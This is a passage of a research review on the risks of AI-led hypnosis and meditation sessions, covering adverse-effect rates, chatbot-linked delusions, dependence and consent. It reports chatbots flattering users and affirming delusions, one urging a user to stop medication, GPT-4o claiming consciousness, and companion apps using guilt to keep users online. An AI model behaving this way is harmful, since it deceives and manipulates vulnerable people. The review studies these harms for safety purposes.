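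Orne relied on clinical impressions, and a simpler explanation is that therapy patients are more troubled to begin with. Under either explanation, Bollinger's 0.47% is probably too low for an app that promises to cure a phobia or build confidence, because such an app is more like therapy than a laboratory test.

### How the question changes the rate

Estimates of how many meditators have side effects range from 1% to about two thirds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?* Much of the difference comes from how researchers ask about them. The psychologist Nicholas Van Dam explains that people asked an open question may leave out an experience because they aren't sure it counts as adverse. A checklist prompts them to mention it.

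In Brown University's *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful* (2021), the researcher Willoughby Britton describes teachers who ask a whole class whether anyone had difficulties that week. People tend not to answer, and are more honest when someone other than the teacher asks specific questions in private. An app could ask such questions in private after every session, so in this respect it could detect problems better than a human teacher does.

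Van Dam, Targett and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*, asked the same 886 American meditators several questions. Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, asked similar questions in two trials of the Healthy Minds Program, an app with recorded meditations and short lessons. Their participants had raised levels of anxiety or depression and little meditation experience.

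| What people reported | Survey of 886 meditators | 315 students, two-week course | 396 adults, four-week course |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one item on a checklist of adverse effects | 78.3% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| A challenging, difficult or distressing experience | 31.4% | 27.9% | 10.1% (distressing only) |
| Impaired ability to function | 9.1% | 6.7% | 3.0% |

In each column, the checklist figure is roughly nine to fourteen times the impairment figure, so any single rate of harm from meditation depends heavily on how harm is defined. The checklist figure overstates harm because many items on the checklist needn't be unpleasant. Of the 166 adults who ticked at least one item, only 73 rated any of their experiences as distressing, and people generally liked becoming more sensitive to sound.

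Impairment is a better measure, though most of it was brief. Of the 21 students who reported it, 14 said it lasted a day or less and three said it lasted more than a week. The rate of distressing experiences among adults who started the four-week course may be higher than the reported 10.1%, because a quarter of them never answered these questions, and people who feel bad after meditating have a reason to stop. In the worst case, if everyone who didn't answer had had a distressing experience, the rate would be 32.8%.

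### Whether meditation causes the distress

People who are already anxious will have some bad days during any four-week course, so Beloborodova and colleagues tried to find out how much of the distress was due to meditation. They looked at 47 adults who had barely meditated. Sixteen had only taken the lessons, and 31 had stopped after a five-minute introductory meditation. These 47 reported adverse experiences about as often as the other participants, and the researchers concluded that meditation probably hadn't caused the experiences.

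That conclusion is too strong. Participants chose how much to meditate, and some of the 47 may have stopped because they disliked it. With so few people, the comparison had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points on the checklist.

*Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices* (Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger randomised trial, gives better evidence. It assigned 5,049 British and American adults to spend five or ten minutes either following a recorded meditation or using the internet as they normally would. Overall, 4.1% reported a distressing experience. The odds were almost the same for meditators as for internet users (odds ratio 1.05, 95% interval 0.76 to 1.47), and meditators were less likely to end up in a clearly worse mood (odds ratio 0.63).

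Finding similar rates of distress in meditators and internet users doesn't prove that meditation is harmless, because some of the internet users may have been reading upsetting news. Distress was also more common in people assigned ten minutes than in those assigned five (odds ratio 1.42), but this comparison included the internet users, so the difference may have had little to do with meditation. The meditators heard only one recording of ten minutes or less, so the results don't show how an hour of hypnosis or a year of nightly sessions would affect people.

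Longer courses have also done well in randomised trials. Beloborodova and colleagues cite three trials of digital meditation in which symptoms of depression or anxiety were less likely to worsen among people who meditated than among those on a waiting list. Together with the trial by Simonsson and colleagues, these results make it unlikely that recorded meditation does more harm than good on average. But it can still harm a small group, because a course that prevents ten people from getting worse and harms two will look protective overall.

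Intensive practice is the most likely place to find such people. In *The varieties of contemplative experience*, Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017) interviewed 60 Western Buddhists who had had difficulties with meditation. Nearly three-quarters had been moderately or severely impaired in some part of their lives, 17% had needed hospital treatment, and symptoms typically lasted one to three years. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* points out that these figures don't measure how common such difficulties are, because only people who had them could take part. The problems began during or soon after a retreat in 72% of cases, but with daily practice in 28%.

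In Van Dam and colleagues' survey, adverse effects were more common in people who were distressed, held unusual beliefs, scored high for psychoticism (a tendency towards psychosis-like thinking) or had attended retreats. Loneliness predicted more frequent adverse experiences in both of Beloborodova and colleagues' trials. Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of meditation related adverse effects in a population based sample*, name childhood adversity as a possible risk factor. These findings don't prove that meditation affects these people worse than other activities would. In Simonsson and colleagues' trial, anxiety and depression were among the best predictors of distress, but they predicted it in the internet users too.

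The trials also leave out some of the people an app might reach. Beloborodova and colleagues excluded severely depressed students from one trial and adults with a history of psychosis or mania from the other. In *On the Safety of Hypnosis*, Reveri, the company behind a hypnosis app, advises people with seizures or psychiatric disorders, especially dissociative or psychotic ones, to consult a doctor first. This advice protects only people who read and follow it.

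### Panic, memories and detachment

Relaxation can be frightening. Hypnosis often produces unfamiliar sensations, such as floating or heaviness, and some people take them as a sign that they are losing control. A guide who then tells them to go deeper, or to pay closer attention to their body, could make the fear worse. Orne thought an authoritarian style was especially risky for people who fear being controlled.

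Painful memories can surface even if the guide never asks about the past. Reliving stressful events was one of the two items that students in Beloborodova and colleagues' trial ticked most often. The researchers suggest that beginners may become more aware of upsetting thoughts before they have learnt to accept them. Asking directly about the past adds to the risk. According to guidance from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), using hypnosis to work through past events may trigger strong emotional reactions. The Sussex scale that Palfi and colleagues used leaves out age regression and dreams because of the same concern.

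Dissociation can make people feel that they are watching themselves from outside, or that their surroundings aren't real. Some meditators want to loosen their sense of self, so an experience that pleases one person can terrify another. Van Dam considers it normal for meditation to make people question their sense of self, but sees distress that disrupts daily life as a warning sign. A suggestion to drift away from the body would soothe most listeners, but it might bring on a symptom in someone with a dissociative disorder.

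A poorly chosen suggestion can cause trouble after the session. Orne describes a student who began eating compulsively after another student hypnotised him to stop smoking, and one who became acutely anxious after a classmate suggested that he would feel compelled to study. Two anecdotes can't establish how often this happens or that hypnosis was the cause. But users will ask AI systems for sessions on smoking and exams, and a system that takes a request for motivation too literally could easily suggest a compulsion to study.

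A session can also stop before the de-induction because the phone rings or the connection drops. Most listeners will probably just open their eyes, but the rare exceptions can be serious. *Adverse Events of Mind-Body Interventions in Children* describes a 13-year-old girl with leukaemia who used self-hypnosis in hospital to control her symptoms and couldn't come out of it by herself. Staff thought her brain might be affected and moved her to an acute care unit. She became alert again with the help of the therapist who had taught her the technique.

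Driving is a more ordinary hazard. *Is there a role for hypnosis in palliative care?* notes that patients sometimes feel less alert for a prolonged period after hypnosis. Someone who plays a session in a parked car before driving home could be slow to react, and someone who plays it while driving could fall asleep. A dull voice and a warm car may be enough to cause either problem, without any special hypnotic state. Trials are unlikely to record such accidents if participants listen in a clinic or laboratory.

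### What a guide can notice

A human guide can see tears, trembling, a clenched jaw or rapid breathing, and can stop to ask what is happening. A system that detects only speech will miss most of these signs, because a listener in distress may say nothing. Silence could mean that the person is relaxed, asleep, frozen with fear or in another room. A system without a microphone or sensors continues the session however the person responds.

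Whoever leads a session has to respond to a bad reaction as well as notice it. Orne recommended dealing with a panic reaction while the patient was still in hypnosis, because waking them might suggest that the therapist couldn't cope. For patients who wouldn't wake up, he found that a second hypnotist could calmly re-establish contact, which took up to ten minutes, and then end the session normally. These are one clinician's judgements, and a company would be unwise to program them into an app as if they were tested procedures. But they show that responding well depends heavily on understanding why a person has reacted badly.

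In the cases Orne saw, the subject usually refused to wake because the hypnotist, often another student, had antagonised them. The hypnotist then became nervous, which made the subject even less responsive. Software has an advantage here because it doesn't get nervous, and a listener has less reason to punish it by staying in a trance. However, the girl in hospital got stuck in a trance without a hypnotist.

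Listeners can also help themselves, as the students in Beloborodova and colleagues' trial did by taking breaks, returning their attention to their breath, or talking to friends, family or a therapist. These methods are harder for someone who is lonely or believes they have to stay until the session ends.

### Reports of delusions linked to chatbots

An AI guide could also respond to an unusual experience by encouraging a false explanation of it. The evidence for this comes from cases involving ordinary chatbots, which the press calls "AI psychosis". *Psychosis* means losing touch with reality, usually through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" isn't a recognised diagnosis, but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. Most cases start with harmless everyday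 use, and the chatbot then gradually affirms and amplifies the person's unusual beliefs. The usual explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them.

Most of the known cases come from journalists. Frances and Ramos's *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, August 2025) collected reports of many kinds of harm. One man with no history of mental illness came to believe that he was living in a simulation, and cut down contact with friends and family on a chatbot's instructions. ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication. Frances and Ramos acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal and that nobody had monitored such harms systematically.

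Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, also rely largely on press reports and court documents. They caution that these cases are probably of several kinds. Some people may have had a psychotic illness that took its subject matter from AI, as such illnesses have done with new technologies for over a century. Stress related to AI may have set off psychosis in others who were already vulnerable. Some may have held strong mistaken beliefs without being psychotic, and some may have had a mood disorder such as mania. The reports don't contain enough information to tell these apart.

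They also do not show how often chatbots cause psychosis, if at all. Tong and colleagues cite a figure of 18 billion messages a week to ChatGPT by July 2025. With that much use, many people would become psychotic while using a chatbot even if it had no effect on them. Heavy use could also be an early symptom, since people who are becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night.

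Researchers can test more directly whether a model affirms delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 scripted cases of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user's beliefs escalate. Other language models score how far the replies confirm the delusion, enable harm and offer help. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), human coders examined conversations with two OpenAI models. They noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". GPT-5 mostly calmed the user down, though one coder wrote that it both redirected and reinforced the delusion in a single sentence. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these results are a poor guide to the models people use today, but they suggest that developers can reduce the problem.

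These tests show that some chatbots reinforce delusions, which makes it plausible that they have made some people worse. *The Dynamics of Delusion* supports this with evidence from real conversations. No one has proven that a chatbot caused psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. But companies that run AI-led sessions have enough reason to act if chatbots may worsen existing delusions, because some of their users will already have them.

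### Mystical conversations

Tong and colleagues sort the reported cases into four themes, two of which resemble a spiritual retreat. In one, users have an awakening or take on a mission to save the world, with the chatbot as guide. In the other, they believe that the AI is conscious or godlike and that they have a special role in waking it. One chatbot called its user "the seer walking inside the cracked machine", and another user received the title "spark bearer" for bringing a persona called Lumina to life. The other two themes are romantic attachment and persecution.

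Mystical content recurs in these cases, but that doesn't make it a distinct condition. The themes come from a few press reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a man who thinks he is a prophet than about one who is vaguely suspicious of his neighbours. People also develop such ideas without AI. *I was trying to save the world*, published in October 2025, documents delusion-like ideas among Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation.

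There is even less evidence that trance is a cause. Tong and colleagues don't describe any hypnotic induction or guided meditation in these cases. Long, repetitive conversations late at night may have had a trance-like effect on some users, but nobody has shown this.

An AI-led session could nevertheless combine two risks that have so far mostly occurred separately. Tong and colleagues draw on a theory that delusions can begin as a search for meaning. A person has a strange sensation, feels anxious and looks for a cause outside themselves. If they are isolated, nobody is there to offer a more ordinary explanation. Meditation can cause such a sensation. A human teacher might reply that many people feel this way and that it passes, whereas a sycophantic model's reply might support the user's belief that they have been chosen.

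People who seek out mystical experiences may be especially at risk. The Harvard Gazette's *Meditation provides calming solace — except when it doesn’t* (2025) describes research in which the strongest predictors of altered states were magical or occult practices, past psychedelic use and contemplating mysteries. These factors also predicted more distress than altered states usually brought. A developer could test for this problem by adapting the scripted cases in *The Psychogenic Machine* so that the user has just finished a session and reports feeling a presence in the room.

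### The case for offering sessions anyway

Serious harm is rare in the trials, and many people benefit. *Meta-analytic evidence on the efficacy of hypnosis* cites three broad reviews of hypnosis, in which the average effects ranged from 0.25 to 1.28 standard deviations. Depression eased noticeably in 55% of the adults who took the four-week Healthy Minds course and worsened noticeably in 12%. There was no untreated group, so it isn't clear how much of either change was due to the course. Of the 40 adults who reported distressing experiences, 36 were still glad to have used the app.

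Many people couldn't see a therapist instead of using an app. They may live too far from one or be unable to pay, and some already turn to general-purpose chatbots. In late 2023, about 10% of the participants in Simonsson and colleagues' trial had already used ChatGPT or similar software to support their mental health. For people in this position, a short breathing exercise that a developer has tested is probably safer than an open-ended conversation with a sycophantic chatbot.

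The same argument doesn't justify offering every kind of session to everyone. The reassuring trials tested fixed recordings of mild content, mostly on people without severe illness. They provide little support for letting an AI improvise an age regression for someone with a history of trauma, or lead a person prone to psychosis through hours of mystical imagery.

Even mild content will be followed by some serious problems if enough people use it. Across Beloborodova and colleagues' two trials, four of 711 people reported impairment lasting more than a week. At that rate, an app with a million similar users would have about 5,600 such cases, whether or not the app caused them. These people may have nobody to turn to. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* cites some evidence that adverse effects are more common after initial instruction, when meditators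 typically have little or no support from teachers and other students. People who learn only from an app may never have had that support.

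## Dependence on an AI guide

People who rely on an app for support may also find it hard to give up. No published study appears to have measured dependence on AI-led hypnosis. Wu and colleagues' meditation trial recorded how often people returned to their AI guide, but not whether they could stop using it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from ordinary chatbots, with a little from research on human hypnotists.

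### Telling regular practice from dependence

Dependence means use that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other support or their own ability to cope. Someone can meditate every day for twenty years without being dependent on it in this sense. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, define "problematic AI use" similarly and take its signs from research on gaming, internet and smartphone use. The signs include distress when the technology is unavailable, needing more of it for the same satisfaction, losing control of the time spent on it, and neglecting work or friends. *Frictionless Love* (2026) also counts relapse as a sign, when someone tries to quit an AI companion (a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner) and fails.

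Heavy use alone is a poor sign of dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which sets out criteria for judging real conversations with AI, doesn't count long or frequent conversations as evidence of dependence. Its main test is whether the person can function normally when the AI is unavailable. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, looks at what chatbot use has displaced, such as sleep, schoolwork and time with other people. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) gives frequency a little more weight. It found that young adults who called themselves dependent used chatbots more often than others did, but not for longer at a time. Existing questionnaires matched these self-assessments poorly.

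Usage logs may not show who depends on an AI guide, so a company would have to ask its users. Two people who play a sleep session every night could have almost identical logs. One forgets her phone on a trip, takes a little longer to fall asleep and thinks no more about it. The other lies awake until three without the app, has stopped going to his weekly meditation class since he got it, and has twice resolved to sleep without it but given in.

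Questionnaires about dependence on gaming or chatbots would need changing before they could be used for AI guides. They usually treat using a technology to escape a bad mood as a warning sign, but that is the ordinary purpose of a relaxation session, so contented users would score too high.

### How reliance could build up

In the simplest case, an anxious person feels calmer after playing a session, and that relief makes them more likely to play another. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes something similar in users of AI companions, who expressed dependence after confiding a problem and receiving support. Dependence can form even if the session doesn't work, because anxiety often eases by itself. Someone who always plays a session when anxious may credit the session and never find out that they could have managed without it.

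Listeners could come to need the voice to fall asleep in a similar way. People tend to fall asleep more easily in familiar conditions, and silence becomes unfamiliar to someone who listens every night. After a bad night without the app, the listener may conclude that they need it, though expecting to sleep badly could have been enough to keep them awake. This account is plausible, but it is not a finding about AI guides. Researchers could test it by having regular listeners alternate between nights with and without the voice. A fixed recording could create the same habit, but an AI voice may be easier to lose because a supplier can change it. One user in *A Responsive Present* felt that an update had removed the personality that made their companion recognisable.

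Companies also have financial reasons to encourage reliance. Those that sell advertising earn more the longer people listen. Subscription companies need renewals, but if they generate each session afresh, heavy use raises their costs, so they would profit most from customers who rarely open the app but are afraid to cancel. Some users have noticed the conflict of interest. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), twelve participants worried about chatbots that tell people what they want to hear, and one called instant feedback without judgement "sort of addicting".

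*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps. Five of them responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or to the fear of missing out, and these tactics increased engagement. This is direct evidence that some companies use attachment to keep people online, though it comes from products that sell companionship. A sleep guide has less opportunity to use such tactics because its users end the session by falling asleep.

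### Rapport and attachment to the guide

*Die virtuelle Reise des Geistes* (Puolakka, 2025), a review of digital hypnosis, describes traditional sessions as relying on rapport, spoken guidance and subtle nonverbal cues. Early followers of Mesmer used "rapport" in a stronger sense, for a special connection that supposedly made the subject respond only to the magnetiser.

In 1962 the psychologist Ronald Shor coined the term "archaic involvement" for a bond in which a hypnotised person relates to the hypnotist somewhat as a child does to a parent. Nash and Spinler later developed a questionnaire to measure it, covering how powerful the person thinks the hypnotist is, the emotional bond and the fear of being judged badly. People who responded more to hypnosis tended to score higher. The bond may strengthen the response, but it is just as possible that people come to see the hypnotist as powerful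 after their arm floats upwards at the hypnotist's suggestion.

These studies measured feelings about a hypnotist, not whether people found it hard to stop seeing one. Still, they give a reason to watch highly suggestible users, who might form the strongest bonds with an AI guide if the same pattern holds. Puolakka lists emotional dependence among the risks of using AI in hypnosis, but the evidence she cites is about companion apps, including romantic attachments to them.

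Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, argues that the riskiest therapeutic chatbots are those that comfort and flatter users without challenging them. The user grows attached but gets no nearer to their goal, whereas a good therapist sometimes disagrees with a client and then repairs the relationship. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it applies less to a ten-minute breathing exercise, where there is nothing to challenge, than to nightly sessions in which a guide soothes someone about a job they ought to leave.

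### What chatbot trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

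An early analysis suggested that using a chatbot by voice reduced loneliness and dependence compared with text, and that this advantage faded among heavy users. The revised analysis found no significant effect of any assigned condition. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were assigned.

The researchers controlled the voice and the topic, but participants decided how much to talk beyond what the trial required. The trial therefore can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people talked more. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Its most useful result for AI-led sessions is that an engaging voice did not measurably increase dependence within a month, although the chatbots held conversations rather than leading people into relaxation.

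*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did find effects of random assignment. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, to personal or political topics, and to a model that could or could not draw on their earlier chats. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes, about the length of a short meditation, every weekday for four weeks. The table gives the differences in points on 100-point scales.

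| Outcome | Warm model compared with cold | Personal topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warm models also left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. People rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. People showed no measurable gain in wellbeing after four weeks with a warm model.

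People clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but this had little effect on their attachment. A warm manner and personal topics seem to influence attachment more, at least over four weeks. An AI guide that asks about the listener's troubles before each session could easily combine a warm manner with personal topics.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they consider a sign of dependence forming. That percentage means little alone, because it comes from sorting people into four groups by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, and random variation would put many people in every group. The randomised comparison is more informative: one more person showed the pattern for every 23 assigned a warm model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the topics were also personal. Even so, "wanting"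 here meant sadness when conversations ended, which is much milder than being unable to stop. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

People can grow more attached to a chatbot without becoming measurably more dependent on it. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Over five weeks, the first group's reported attachment rose by about 33 percentage points. Dependence did not measurably increase in either group, though 14.8% of participants reported at least one of five symptoms, such as withdrawal or loss of control.

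A year later, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the same people and found no lasting effect of the original assignment. Problematic use averaged 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint. The true share may be higher because those who didn't return had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition (74%, compared with 47% of those who returned). The researchers also left out the two items that are probably most relevant to dependence, anxiety when the AI is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire covered them.

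People's motives for using AI predicted problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for much of this link. For people with social motives, this emotional use accounted for 77% of the link, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. Some of this effect comes from how problematic use is measured, because the original scale includes turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Emotional use also can't help identify the users at risk in a relaxation app, because nearly everyone there has come to manage their feelings.

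Researchers can also test for dependence by taking AI away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the break ended, problematic use had fallen in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

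In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished the trial went the full two weeks without AI, so most of them could evidently stop when paid to. But everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and a seriously dependent person would probably have declined. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the fall in loneliness may not apply to sessions that people play alone in bed. An AI guide is more likely to reduce human contact if it replaces a class or a therapist.

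### What dropout reveals

Most people stop using meditation apps too soon to become dependent on them. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, about 95% of active users had stopped within a month. There is less evidence on hypnosis apps, which may lose users for different reasons, since many people try hypnosis for a single problem such as smoking.

People also stop for good reasons. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) found that, among people who ask AI for advice about communicating with others, those who felt it had improved their relationships were more inclined to cut back, while those who saw little effect were more likely to carry on. A meditation app could likewise lose some users because it has taught them what they wanted to learn, and they would look the same in its retention figures as people who got bored.

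High dropout is good evidence against widespread dependence, but it is weak evidence about the people who remain. If an app with a million active users loses 95% of them, 50,000 remain. If 6.1% of those had problems like those Suh and colleagues measured, about 3,000 people would be affected. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because the 6.1% comes from users of ordinary chatbots, and people who stay with an app may differ from those who leave.

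A guide that feels like a companion may also keep people using it longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, about a year apart. Of the 439 who answered both surveys, 331 still used chatbots. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. These are correlations, and 63% of the original participants never answered the second survey. In Wu and colleagues' trial, use of the personalised guide showed no sign of declining over the two weeks of free practice. But the app sent everyone a daily reminder, and two weeks is too short to show whether a habit has become hard to break.

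### Guides that people can outgrow

A developer could instead aim to make the guide unnecessary. In self-hypnosis, people learn to take themselves through the induction, the suggestions and the return to alertness. Therapists already teach self-hypnosis, sometimes as the main treatment for pain. An AI guide could work towards this by explaining less each week and leaving longer silences, until it only marks the start and end of a session.

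One participant in the MindfulAgents trial said that beginners need a teacher, but experts need the app to "get out of their way". The app currently lets users choose how much guidance they get. Wu and colleagues suggest that a future version could gradually change from an instructor into a quieter companion. They also want it to sense stress and offer support before the user asks. These two aims conflict, because users get less practice at noticing their own stress if the app detects it for them.

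There is some indirect evidence that designs like these could work. In the trial of recordings for hot flashes, the women's improvement lasted at least six weeks after the prescribed listening ended, although some may have kept playing the recordings. Kirk and colleagues' participants found cold models as helpful as warm ones and came to find the cold ones more engaging over the month, so a guide can probably be less friendly without being less useful. But the coldest version went too far, since 15.8% of the people who chose to say goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions.

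Planned breaks might also help. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, people banned from using AI for two weeks still reported using it less two weeks after the ban ended than people banned for one day. Usage records shared by some participants showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

None of this shows that teaching people to practise alone prevents dependence on a guide. A direct trial would give everyone the same AI guide for a month, then randomly assign half of them to a version that gradually reduces its guidance. Some weeks later, the researchers would switch off both versions for a week and compare how people slept, how distressed they were and how many asked for the guide back. A company that depends on subscription renewals has little reason to run such a trial, since the best result would be that customers no longer need to pay. A company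 that sold a fixed-price course with an end date would not have that conflict.

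## Consent and safeguards for a session

Someone who starts an AI-led session agrees to suggestions they haven't heard and that the system often hasn't written yet. They may also be slower to object once the session begins, because the guide encourages them to stop judging what they hear. The hypnotised students who reached for a snake said they had thought less about the consequences.

Consent has to cover kinds of suggestion rather than exact words, and the safeguards have to work even if the listener never objects. No published trial appears to have tested such safeguards in AI-led sessions, so the evidence comes from the practice of human hypnotists, experiments on how people react to the label "AI", and trials of placebos given openly.

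### What clinicians explain first

Clinicians reduce the uncertainty by describing the session beforehand. In *Effects of perioperative clinical hypnosis on heart rate variability*, patients awaiting cancer surgery gave informed consent to hypnosis and heard an overview of the session. Each patient also chose the relaxing place the clinician would ask them to imagine.

In the American Society of Clinical Hypnosis' sample form, *Informed Consent for Clinical Hypnosis* (2024), patients confirm that the clinician has explained the reasons for hypnosis, the alternatives and the common myths. The form also warns that exploring problems under hypnosis may cause distress and that courts may not accept anything the patient remembers once hypnosis begins. Wells (2026) writes in *Ethics and Code of Conduct* that consent must be voluntary and that competent patients have "the right to make bad decisions".

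Professional standards on consent to hypnosis are looser than the use of a consent form suggests. The International Society of Hypnosis' *Code of Ethics* (2018) calls for information and consent when hypnosis involves stress or risk. *Ethics and Code of Conduct* (Cherry, 2026), a training course for clinicians, leaves open whether formal consent is necessary.

The closest precedent for an AI service is the American Society of Clinical Hypnosis' *Statement on Making and Selling Hypnosis Electronic Recordings for General Consumption* (2006), because people play these recordings with no clinician present. Members who sell them must explain what the recording is for, what it can't do, what will happen and whether research supports it. They must also tell listeners not to play the recording while driving, to stop if it causes problems and to inform any therapist treating them.

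An AI service could copy nearly all of this, though many users will skip a long screen of text. But the maker of a recording knows every word of it, and the statement is also meant to list the maker's licence and qualifications, which an AI doesn't have. A company could name the clinician who approved its templates and say that nobody has checked the finished session. ASCH Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Hypnosis* (2024) suggests that therapists might review all AI-generated content before use. They could do this for a library of stored sessions, but not for sessions that a model writes while the user waits.

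### Before the session

The company should first tell users that an AI leads the session, whether any person is listening and whose voice they will hear. Jauffret and Abreu warn that realistic avatars could make patients believe a human is guiding them. A listener who believes this may wait for help from someone who isn't there. The American Society of Clinical Hypnosis' *Practical Masterclass on Using AI in Hypnotherapy* (2026) includes voice cloning among its tools, so a patient could hear their own therapist's voice in a session the therapist has never listened to.

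Users also need to know who runs the service and how it makes money. In the experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface exposed an AI agent's manipulative tactics to some participants, who then intended to rely on its advice less than the others did (*d* = −0.52). Everyone later learned the agent's true incentive, but those who had seen its tactics exposed still rated the advice lower. So a warning at the time seems to have an effect that a later disclosure doesn't reproduce. It may reduce trust in honest companies too, because both groups ended the experiment trusting AI in general less.

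The user and the service should agree on one goal, and the service should list the kinds of suggestion it will use, such as relaxation, imagery or a posthypnotic cue. This protects people from suggestions they would have refused, limits the model's freedom to improvise, and gives a reviewer something to compare the transcript with. The recommendation is based on clinical custom, since nobody seems to have tested whether a list changes which suggestions listeners accept.

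If a session includes a hypnotic induction, the company should call it hypnosis. Sanger and Pietras (2026), in *Phenomenological-control framing of suggestion-based interventions*, propose that clinicians describe such procedures as a way for patients to shape their own experience, while explaining that some responses may feel automatic. That description is accurate and might ease people's fear of losing control, but Sanger and Pietras insist that clinicians shouldn't use it to hide the connection with hypnosis. Companies will be tempted to hide it. In a survey that Sanger and Pietras cite, 83% of anaesthesia providers endorsed positive suggestion but only 42% supported hypnosis.

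Warnings can do harm. *Hypnosis in a specialist palliative care setting* argues that whatever a clinician tells a frightened patient acts partly as a suggestion, and that an unenthusiastic offer may lower confidence in the treatment. A long list of side effects could likewise cause some of them, much as headaches spread among the students who shared a car to Orne's laboratory. This is a good reason to keep warnings short and calm and to tell people what to do if something goes wrong, but not to leave the warnings out.

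Screening should depend on the content of the session. Power's *Hypnosis for Anxiety* describes a trial by the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and the company Entrancing Entertainment, which aims to develop an AI system that can assess and induce calm or trance. According to Veeva's *hypnosis based machine learning biomarker study*, which appears to describe the same trial, the researchers exclude people with serious phobias of insects, enclosed spaces or heights that the imagery might trigger. An app could ask users about their fears and avoid imagery that involves them.

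The trial also excludes people with an active substance use disorder and long-term users of psychoactive or antiepileptic medication. An anxiety app that applied the same rules would turn away many of its customers, but without them it would give the system to people its developers had never tested it on.

Voice and body data need separate consent, because a person may want the session without letting a company record their voice or pulse. Huetwohl (2026), a neurologist who also practises medical hypnosis, gives clinicians sample wording for introducing software that transcribes consultations. The clinician tells the patient that a "supporting technology" will take neutral notes and that everything remains confidential, and the patient then decides whether to agree. The wording doesn't mention AI or explain where the recording goes, so the patient can't properly judge what they are agreeing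 to.

If listeners refuse microphone access, the session is less safe because the system can't hear them ask it to stop. Software on the phone could listen only for a few stop words and delete the audio immediately. That would remove most of the conflict between privacy and safety.

### Whether the label "AI" weakens the session

Hypnosis depends partly on what people expect, so telling them the guide is an AI might make it less effective. Huetwohl had clinicians explore this at a 2026 conference of the American Society of Clinical Hypnosis. They listened to a group trance, then spent two minutes silently noticing how they felt and which image or sensation stood out. She waited until after this to explain in detail how she had made the trance.

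The trance began as a recording in German. ElevenLabs software transcribed it, and ChatGPT 5.2 translated it into English with instructions to keep the vivid, hypnotic language. ElevenLabs then generated a voice from a two-minute sample, and Huetwohl added pauses and music by hand. In a second reflection, she asked the clinicians whether the trance had felt hypnotic, what changed once they knew about the AI, and how knowing this affected trust or authority.

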